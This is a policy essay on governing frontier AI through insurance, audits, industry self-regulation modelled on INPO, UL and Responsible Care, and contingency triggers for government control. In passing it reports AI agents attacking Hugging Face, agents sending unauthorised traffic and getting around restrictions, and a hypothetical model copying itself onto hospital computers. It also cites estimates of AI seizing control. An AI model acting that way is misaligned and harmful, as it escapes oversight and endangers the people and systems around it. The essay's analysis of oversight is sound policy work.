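Some specialist insurers are more selective. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, links insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. To be certified, a company undergoes an audit of its policies and safeguards. It also faces thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, according to LRQA, a commercial partner. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained an insurance policy after it was certified.

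Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". That is true in principle, but he sells both the standard and the insurance. Neither his statement nor the number of simulated attacks shows that certified agents cause fewer accidents. Independent figures comparing claims against certified and uncertified companies would be much better evidence. Trout also works for AIUC, although he says the company did not fund his paper.

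Frontier developers' general liability and cyber policies probably cover many ordinary accidents, but Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. AIUC estimates, in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. That estimate comes from a company that sells insurance, but if it is roughly right, Munich Re's largest policy would cover 0.05 per cent of the damage.

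George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but he told the Journal that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He also has a commercial interest as a seller of insurance, though Munich Re's limit supports his point. Small policies may still be useful, because insurers often test a system before covering it, which gives outsiders some evidence of its reliability.

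Insurance policies that protect executives could have more influence. David Sacks has suggested that when staff report a safety problem under the White House Accord, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. Directors might then fix problems quickly to protect themselves, but they might also discourage employees from writing them down.

### Lessons from nuclear insurance

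Nuclear power is the best-known case in which the US government made rare and enormous losses partly insurable. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant owners to carry insurance and caps their liability. Each reactor site now carries $500 million in private cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, wherever it happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across 95 reactors.

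The shared layer gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, and the industry also runs its own peer inspections. But the public remains exposed to losses above the cap. Critics call the Act a subsidy because plant owners do not pay for the full risk they create. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

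Trout applies this model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Victims could sue only the developer, which would make claims simpler and insurance cheaper, but businesses using the AI carelessly would have less reason to fear lawsuits. Trout's later paper recommends a specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the few developers it covers. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, because it would still be bearing its own risk.

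Five developers could match the nuclear industry's $15 billion pool if each promised $3 billion. This would help the victims of a large accident and give the developers a reason to watch each other, but it would do much less about the largest risks. If the company with $50 billion in assets bought another $20 billion of insurance, victims of a $60 billion disaster could collect all of their losses instead of 83 per cent, but victims of a trillion-dollar disaster could collect only 7 per cent instead of 5.

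Price-Anderson also works alongside a federal regulator that licenses and inspects every reactor and has the power to shut down dangerous plants, so the insurance has never had to replace that power.

### Customers, cloud providers and investors

A bank that buys an AI system can demand safety terms that no law requires. Its contract might require an independent certificate and notice of any serious incident within 24 hours, and let the bank leave without penalty if the system fails a test. Many large customers already insist on liability and cyber insurance, and Trout says developers can hardly do business with them without it.

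| Who applies pressure | What the contract can require | What they can withhold | Why they may not use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Certificates, incident notices, insurance | Sales | They care most about harm to themselves |
| Cloud providers | Security checks and safety conditions for large training runs | Computing power | They earn more when developers train more |
| Investors | Board seats, safety reports, a say in releases | Money for the next model | They want the company to grow |

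A bank will complain or switch providers if its AI agent invents refunds, but it loses little if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Trout therefore finds that market pressure is much weaker against harm to outsiders than against harm to customers.

Insurance and certification can work together commercially. ElevenLabs, for example, accepted repeated outside testing and could then offer customers an insured product. But it was selling voice agents to businesses, and a certificate helped it make sales. A customer that asked a frontier developer to delay its best model for three months would be asking for a much larger sacrifice, and might lose access to the model while its competitors kept using it. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, they blamed incidents and inadequate controls, not pressure from customers.

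Cloud providers could apply pressure faster, because a developer cannot quickly replace the computers it needs for a large training run. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so the companies best placed to stop a run also profit if it succeeds. Their contracts would need to specify which test results or incidents allow them to suspend service, or a developer could sue for breach.

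A lawsuit over a killing by a ChatGPT user illustrates the conflict. The victim's estate alleges that Microsoft, through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, approved the release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If the allegation is true, Microsoft had both a formal role in the decision and a large financial stake, and still allowed the release.

Investors may gain influence as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic has already had to warn prospective shareholders about the Federal Trade Commission's investigation, and shareholders may sue a company that hides a serious safety problem from them. In May 2026 former OpenAI employees tried to use this pressure by warning SpaceX's investors about xAI's safety record. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, while they share in all the profits if a risky model succeeds. They therefore have good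 reason to object to a danger that threatens the share price, but much less reason to pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

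## What happened when other industries governed themselves?

Customers and investors care mostly about their own losses, but a company's rivals can have reason to care about the harm it does to strangers. If the public blames a whole industry for one company's accident, every company has an interest in how the others behave. Several industries have acted on that interest, with very different results.

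### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power in the United States for every utility, not just the one responsible. The country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of what followed, takes its title from this shared danger.

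INPO writes its standards with the utilities, and they often go beyond what the law requires. Roughly every two years, each plant has either a full review by 18 to 25 experts or a smaller visit. The reviewers watch operators handle simulated emergencies. Many of them work at other utilities, so they know what a well-run plant looks like. INPO describes this work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

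INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), 1 means excellent and 5 means that the margin of safety is substantially reduced. INPO gives the score privately to the utility's chief executive. It has also compared plants in front of the chief executives at its annual conference, where a poor score is embarrassing because everyone in the room could suffer from an accident at that plant.

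If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can also suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007 it had never done so, but it said suspension would limit a utility's ability to buy insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures the utilities' own property rather than their liability to the public, reads INPO's reports for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* notes that NEIL writes essentially all of this property insurance in the country, so a utility that lost its cover would have almost nowhere else to buy it.

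Executives can lose their jobs because of this pressure. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO told the owner's directors that senior management had failed to correct the plant's problems, and the company's two top executives soon left.

INPO's inspections supplemented the NRC's. GAO's *Nuclear regulation*, a 1991 review by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of inspecting plants itself. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants secret because it believes staff speak more freely that way. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the campaign group Public Citizen compared some of these reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed.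 INPO's inspectors were therefore finding problems the government had missed, but people living near the plants did not hear about them.

The plants did become much more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' accident rate and total radiation dose had both fallen by a factor of seven.

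It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. The figures come from INPO itself, and nobody can compare members with non-members because every American nuclear operator joined. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded plants that ran without interruption. Rees considers INPO a success, but his book is a case study, so it is better evidence of how INPO pressured utilities than of how many accidents it prevented.

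INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. The damage had built up over years in which both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and had every other American plant study the case.

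### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and people who did not live near a chemical plant drew little distinction between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

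The chemical companies had much the same motive as the nuclear utilities, but they built a far weaker system, Responsible Care, which one of their association's directors described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, but each company chose its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" without saying how much, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

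King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using federally required reports on toxic emissions. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect of a plant of its size and type.

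Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before, but members did not.

King and Lenox are cautious about blaming the programme. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced emissions, but weaker reason to think it did harm. It did not measure accidents, although an accident had prompted the programme.

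The most likely explanation is that membership made careful and careless companies look alike. A heavy polluter could join, gain some respectability and change very little. An Australian study of the programme, *Policing Pollution* (1994), had already identified such collective action problems. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that when self-regulation fails, the harm often falls on the whole industry instead of the company responsible.

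The industry later changed its rules. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with third-party verification. Outside auditors also began certifying members' management systems. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

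With outside certification, a company no longer grades itself, but the certifier mainly checks how the company manages its plants, not how much they emit. The company also pays for the check, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the reform led members to pollute less.

### Underwriters Laboratories

A certificate has more influence when a company cannot sell its product without one. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were paying for the damage that faulty wiring caused. UL tests products such as cables, heaters and fire doors, and writes many of the standards itself. Its inspectors also visit factories without warning to check that the goods made there match the sample UL tested.

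Federal law did not require manufacturers to get UL approval. But insurers preferred buildings with UL-approved equipment, and cities and states adopted electrical codes that let local inspectors reject unapproved parts. Manufacturers without the UL label therefore lost even customers who did not care about safety.

Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, so it has the same conflict of interest as other paid auditors. But UL is better able than an AI auditor to resist pressure from a client, because it has thousands of clients and its label is valuable only while inspectors trust it. Losing that trust would hurt UL more than losing any one manufacturer's business.

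UL can also write a standard quickly. Hoverboards, the self-balancing electric scooters, began catching fire in homes in late 2015. Within months UL published requirements for their electrical systems. In February 2016 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission gave companies a reason to comply by warning that it could seize boards that did not meet the requirements.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

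Some companies make DNA to order and post it to researchers who submit a genetic sequence online. Someone with bad intentions could order pieces of a dangerous virus, so in 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promise to screen sequences and customers, and the consortium says they have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

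Screening costs money because staff have to examine suspicious orders. A supplier that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster, while still benefiting from the trust that careful suppliers have earned for the industry.

The missing 20 per cent matters more in DNA synthesis than it would in the chemical industry. If companies responsible for 80 per cent of a pollutant halve their emissions, the total falls by 40 per cent. But even if suppliers with 80 per cent of DNA synthesis capacity screen perfectly, a determined attacker can order from another supplier. Some AI risks work the same way. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, however well other developers protect theirs.

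Many suppliers also screen badly. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The federal government's screening guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration adopted a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, so suppliers that didn't screen would have lost customers. But in May 2025, before the policy had taken full effect, Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

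### Does self-regulation need the threat of law?

| Scheme | Who set the rules | Who inspected | What a violator faced | What government stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO and the utilities | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Pressure from other chief executives and its own board; possible loss of insurance | A federal regulator that can shut a plant |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The trade association | Each company assessed itself | Expulsion, which the association did not use | A general threat of stricter environmental law |
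| UL | UL and other standards bodies | UL | Loss of the label and the sales that depend on it | Local inspectors who can reject unapproved equipment |
| DNA screening | The consortium, for its members | Mostly the suppliers themselves | Loss of membership | Voluntary guidance, and a purchasing rule that the next administration reopened |

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the idea that companies regulate themselves because they expect that government will if they don't. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examined environmental agreements in Europe and found that the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. Responsible Care may have started this way too. The trade magazine Chemical Processing mentions the view that it was partly a defence against an "avalanche of regulation" after Bhopal.

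But companies that sign an agreement because of a threat may not keep it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Congress will pass a law that would cost each of five companies $100 million. If all five regulate themselves, at a cost of $20 million each, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Each company spends $20 million to reduce its expected loss by $40 million, so the agreement is worth making. Now suppose one company secretly stops complying, and this raises the chance only to 18 per cent. That company saves $20 million and its expected loss rises by $8 million, so it does better by cheating.

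The threat of a new environmental law gave each chemical company only a weak reason to do its share, because the law would have affected clean and dirty companies alike. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, can shut one badly run plant and leave the others open. King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups, and often use third parties to check compliance.

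Threats of legislation can also backfire. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* studies European transport companies' attempt to agree on common standards for containers that move between ships, trains and lorries. The companies were already making progress when the European Commission tried to speed them up by credibly threatening harsh legislation. Their cooperation then broke down, and the political fight that followed ended with looser rules than before. A company that expects to win such a fight may spend money on lobbying instead of meeting a standard.

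Self-regulation doesn't always need a threat of law. The container companies made progress without one, and fire insurers supported UL because they wanted to pay for fewer fires. But when a company can profit by cheating, someone has to be able to punish that company in particular. The punishment can come from an insurer or a building inspector, not just a national regulator.

### How AI compares with nuclear power

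| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 27 INPO members in 2007, all of which needed a federal licence | About five leading American developers, with others close behind and abroad |
| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant could threaten them all | Partly shared, but customers can switch to a developer they trust more |
| Common insurer | NEIL covers nearly all the utilities' property | None |
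| Measurable safety | Automatic shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures | Incident reports and tests, which models may recognise as tests |
| Standing regulator | The NRC | None in the United States; the European Commission for models on the EU market |

The clearest similarity between AI and nuclear power is the small number of companies. Five developers could agree on an inspection system more easily than 160 chemical companies could. But nobody can run an American reactor without a licence, whereas a developer that dislikes an AI institute's rules can stay out and keep selling. Nuclear utilities also faced little competition when they founded INPO, because many sold electricity in separate territories. Their engineers could help another utility without helping it take their employer's customers. OpenAI would have more reason to worry about Anthropic's engineers inspecting its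 training runs, so an AI version of INPO would need permanent staff for much of the work that INPO gives to engineers from other utilities.

AI companies share some of the damage from each other's accidents, but a developer can also gain from a rival's failure by advertising itself as safer. A nuclear utility could hardly do that, because customers had no choice of supplier.

Developers could create a common insurer without waiting for Congress. Like NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, it would need access to inspection reports and a policy that members cannot easily replace. The second requirement is harder to meet in AI because the largest developers can afford to cover all but the worst losses themselves.

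Measuring safety may be the hardest problem. INPO could tell from many small failures that a plant was getting worse long before a serious accident, and UL can overload a cable until it burns. Good test results are weaker evidence that an AI model is safe, so an AI institute could start with what it can measure more reliably, such as how often agents get around their restrictions and how quickly a company notices.

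An industry can also set up a body like INPO without making it independent. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. *Safety is not proprietary*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, called for more effective government oversight and for the industry to transform its own safety culture. The oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power because it believes this would damage its credibility. The Frontier Model Forum, which already shares warnings among developers, would need similar limits on lobbying and its own inspectors before it could do INPO's job.

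Because the United States has no AI regulator, an AI institute would also have to publish more than INPO does, even though some employees might then tell its inspectors less. INPO can promise utilities confidentiality because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its own assessments, as it did again in March 2026. If AI companies copied INPO's secrecy now, the public would have no official assessments to rely on instead.

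## What should a contingency plan contain, and when should government take over?

Without a federal regulator to rely on, AI developers and state governments need to decide before a crisis who would do what. Much existing planning starts from how much governments are willing to intervene.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Each plan suits a different level of political will.

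| Plan | What governments do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and others agree to slow down and check each other's compliance | Spend years on safety research under the agreement |
| B | The US government buys time for American developers, for example by sabotaging foreign projects | Use the extra time for safety work |
| C | Little | The leading developer gives up its lead to work on safety |
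| D | Little | Race, while perhaps ten people inside each company push for safety measures |

Greenblatt put the chance of AI seizing control at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. By July 2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent. These figures are informed guesses, because although he came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, nobody has a record of forecasting an event like this.

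That July he and others published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040, audit data centres and share research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

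Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the replies. Many critics say that neither government would ever agree. Others reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Plan A would probably fail as written but might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development altogether. The project's members recommend against starting with a shutdown because they expect such an agreement to be unstable.

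*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that events will never follow the plan exactly. Greenblatt's best defence is that a partial version would still help, because much of the benefit comes from verification and openness about research. Outside auditors can start on both without a treaty. Audits are also worth having if Lee is right about superintelligence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent.

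Without federal action, developers are left with Plans C and D. The pauses of 2026 were small steps towards Plan C, but the leading developers release models within weeks of each other, so none has much of a lead to give up. They could gain more time by pausing together, but such an agreement would carry antitrust risk.

Work on the weaker plans can still be worthwhile, because a modest improvement to a likely future can be worth as much as a small chance of a much better one. In Greenblatt's newer figures, the risk is 45 per cent under Plan D and 19 per cent under Plan A. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A by 5 percentage points. That cuts the overall risk by 0.05 × (45 − 19), or 1.3 points. Suppose instead that better audits would lower the risk under Plan D to 42 per cent, and that the world has a 70 per cent chance of ending up with Plan D. The audits then cut the overall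 risk by 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 points. The 5, 42 and 70 are invented for illustration.

### A start that one company can make

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with publication, then moving to contracts and then to law. A developer would first publish who can stop a training run or release and who can override them. It would record each important decision and name the person responsible. It would also publish how long each model took to build and how long a full independent review took. Finally, it would publish which checks it must finish before its next major step, though none of these measures would oblige it to slow down.

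The contract would go further by placing a supervisor inside the company who could stop it from training above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability, or running autonomous agents outside a closed environment. The supervisor would take a concern to a named manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. Participating developers would pay into a common fund, and none could dismiss its own supervisor. A developer could quickly appeal a stop, and the public would learn of every override.

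Measuring how long a review takes is a good idea. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. With a delay like that, a developer could launch a new model before understanding what the previous one had done.

The contract's main stops would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. This clause creates a legal problem because it would be evidence of an agreement between rivals, so the companies would probably need a state to authorise and supervise the scheme. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, which is why they want legislation to follow. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted their proposal.

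### Four situations to prepare for

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that a plan should cover several possible futures, because comparing them shows which measures depend on the fewest conditions. The table below, the author's own synthesis, applies this approach to four ways federal action could fall short and shows who besides the federal government could do each task.

| | Continued deadlock | State laws blocked, no federal duties | Federal law without staff | Sudden serious incident |
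|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | States and standards bodies | Standards bodies and developers | Private bodies supply technical detail for the federal rules | Nobody has time; existing standards apply |
| Obtaining information | State incident reports; auditors | Auditors under contract; lawsuits | Auditors who report to the agency | Auditors already inside; warnings between developers |
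| Deciding what is allowed | Developers, or a supervisor with a contractual power to stop them | Developers, or a supervisor with a contractual power to stop them | Auditors can advise, but the agency must decide | Developers and cloud providers |
| Enforcing the decision | State attorneys general, insurers and customers | Insurers and customers, including states | State attorneys general, if Congress lets them | Courts and cloud providers |
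| Correcting harm | Courts and insurers | Courts, if the ban spares tort claims | Courts and insurers | Insurers and a shared fund |
| Ready beforehand | Audit contracts for 2027; pooled fees | Contracts that do not rely on state AI laws; purchasing terms | Fees for agency staff; a list of qualified auditors | Tested shutdowns, protected logs, emergency contacts and a draft law |
| Left undone | Binding a developer that stays outside | Binding outsiders; public incident reports | Prompt decisions on hard cases | Compensation beyond the fund's limit |

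Deadlock is the most likely of these, since the president can veto any bill until January 2029. Outside checks will be weakest in 2027, before Illinois's audits begin. Developers could start a year early by giving auditors the access and publishing the summaries that Illinois will require. This would also expose problems in the Illinois rules before anyone has to follow them.

If Congress blocked state laws, a contract promising an auditor "the access Illinois requires" might become worthless, so the contract should list the records the auditor can see. States could still set terms when they buy AI systems. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency insist on particular labour terms for a harbour clean-up because the agency was buying construction work, even though federal law kept states from regulating such terms. But in 1986 the Court had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy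 from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because it saw the refusal as punishment. A state that buys an AI system should therefore require an audit of that system, not of everything the developer does. Congress could also extend its ban to the terms states set as buyers.

A federal agency without enough staff could use private auditors to examine models, but it would have to make the binding decisions itself. Congress could help by charging developers fees, as it does with drug companies, and by letting state attorneys general enforce the law, as it does with children's online privacy. Congress should also specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Developers would gain from an understaffed agency if they could then release their models, but would have a reason to support a bigger agency budget if they had to wait.

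Money and legal powers are not always enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, a bank that collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its own powers, but never the strongest.

A sudden incident leaves no time to negotiate. If a model starts copying itself onto hospital computers on a Friday night, its developer has to shut it down, preserve the logs, and warn the hospitals and any rival with a similar model, all within hours. The developer can do this without a new law if the engineer on duty has the authority, the company has rehearsed the shutdown, and its cloud contract allows immediate suspension. Stock exchanges similarly decide in advance how far prices must fall before they halt trading.

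The federal government may also issue an order suddenly, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. After a disaster, Congress may use whatever text is available, so developers and states need a draft law that specifies who can review such an order and when it ends.

### Triggers for public control

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement expected the government to take over the AI companies, since they are unpopular and the Defense Production Act gives it broad powers. A president who tried this without Congress's approval might lose in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could deal with most of the danger by giving a public body the power to inspect the companies and stop them, without taking ownership.

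A promise to create that power "if self-regulation fails" is too vague, because companies and their critics will disagree about whether it has failed. The table instead lists events that outsiders could observe. It too is the author's synthesis, and its deadlines are only examples.

| Event | Who would notice | Task that should move to government |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that has agreed to an audit withholds a listed record for 30 days | The auditor, which publishes the refusal | Obtaining information, through a legal right of access |
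| A developer neither fixes nor rebuts a serious finding within 60 days, or releases the model first | Readers of the audit report | Deciding, through a public review of the release |
| A leading developer has no independent auditor by a published date | Anyone | Setting standards, with compulsory audits for all leading developers |
| A developer twice releases a model before auditors have finished reviewing the last one | The auditor | Deciding, with a legal minimum of completed checks |
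| A victim, employee or rival reveals a serious incident that the developer had kept quiet | Officials and the press | Obtaining information and enforcing, through reporting duties with penalties |
| A developer or its auditor gives a model the highest danger rating | Readers of the published rating | Deciding, with public approval before wider release |

If a private scheme fails at one task, having government take over only that task is easier to defend than replacing the whole scheme, and it keeps useful auditors in place. An auditor may have demanded irrelevant records or made a mistake, so an official should check the facts and hear from the developer before any new duty takes effect.

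Most of these events would show that private governance was already failing, and by then it may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. The danger rating, by contrast, applies even to a developer that has followed all its own rules. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would have met this trigger. But the trigger also gives developers a reason to rate their models lower, so the auditor should make its own rating.

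The third event could happen as soon as 31 December 2026, the White House Accord's deadline for hiring auditors, but missing that deadline carries no penalty. A state could add consequences by passing a law whose duties begin only when a named official certifies that one of these events has happened. In 1892, the Supreme Court upheld a federal tariff law that worked this way. The certificate should come from an official because otherwise a private auditor would decide when the law applies. Congress could still preempt such a law.

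### Do private rules keep stricter laws away?

Legislators may be slow to use these triggers if a private scheme has convinced the public that somebody is dealing with the problem. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this effect with voters, environmental activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked how strongly people supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In different versions of the programme, companies promised to use either 30 or 70 per cent recycled plastic, and either half or all of them took part.

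Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict laws in all three groups, most of all when every company joined. In the political simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases without a voluntary programme, 16 per cent when all companies adopted the weaker programme, and 4 per cent when all adopted the stronger one. If every company joined, an industry could therefore get most of the political benefit of the stronger programme from the weaker one, a reduction of 52 percentage points compared with 64.

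This is a good reason to be wary of the White House Accord, in which six large companies accepted vague terms. But the experiments measured what people said about environmental policy, and the simulations did not follow real bills. Company action might also draw attention to a danger and increase demand for a law. Delay can be a problem even when private rules are useful. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a formal model of how regulators, companies and boycotts interact, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

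Private rules have also become law. Before the Federal Reserve existed, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Government later took over this kind of supervision by statute. The example is only partly encouraging, because the clearing house opened in 1853 and the Federal Reserve Act passed only in 1913, after a severe banking panic in 1907.

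AI is a faster example. Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and within a few years California required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a model, but the law kept their main weakness, which is that each developer writes its own.

A private scheme is more likely to lead to a good law if it has an end date and publishes its failures. The 2023 White House commitments had no end date, so the companies never had to explain to the public why the commitments were still in place. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies monitor what companies do and report it publicly, which would make it harder for an industry to get credit just because every company had signed.

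### Who chose the private governors?

AI companies have chosen their own private overseers, and the people who live with the risks have had no part in the choice. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, and OpenAI chose Apollo. Auditors with technical skill are qualified to estimate the chance that a model will enable a major attack, but that skill doesn't qualify them to decide whether faster medical research justifies the risk.

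Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can dismiss a private supervisor and who pays its pension. If the answer to either question is the developer, the supervisor is not independent. A state could appoint the trustees of a common fund after public hearings, keep the developers' representatives in a minority, and let a public official remove a trustee for misconduct. Smaller companies and open-weight developers should also have a say.

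Someone with public authority should also be able to overrule the private supervisor, whether it stops a model or clears one. A developer will appeal if the supervisor stops its model, but has no reason to appeal if the supervisor wrongly clears it. Hospitals, outside researchers and others at risk should therefore be able to challenge a clearance. To prevent endless delays, the rules could require them to show new evidence or identify a test that the auditor left out.

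Appeals need a public record. The private body should publish its funding, its conflicts of interest, and its decisions with the reasons for them. Some evidence will have to stay secret, but the public can still learn that a decision was made, who made it, and when the secrecy will end. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, which would help show whether a supervisor that never stops anything has been lucky or is too timid to intervene.

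Government control also needs limits. Some critics of Plan A fear that government control of computing power would lead to authoritarian rule. Mowshowitz replies that accepting real sacrifices to deal with a large danger is not authoritarian rule. That is a fair defence of inspections that a court can review, but a weak defence of an emergency order with no end date. An order to stop a model could lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it, which would give officials time to act and require them to explain their decision afterwards.
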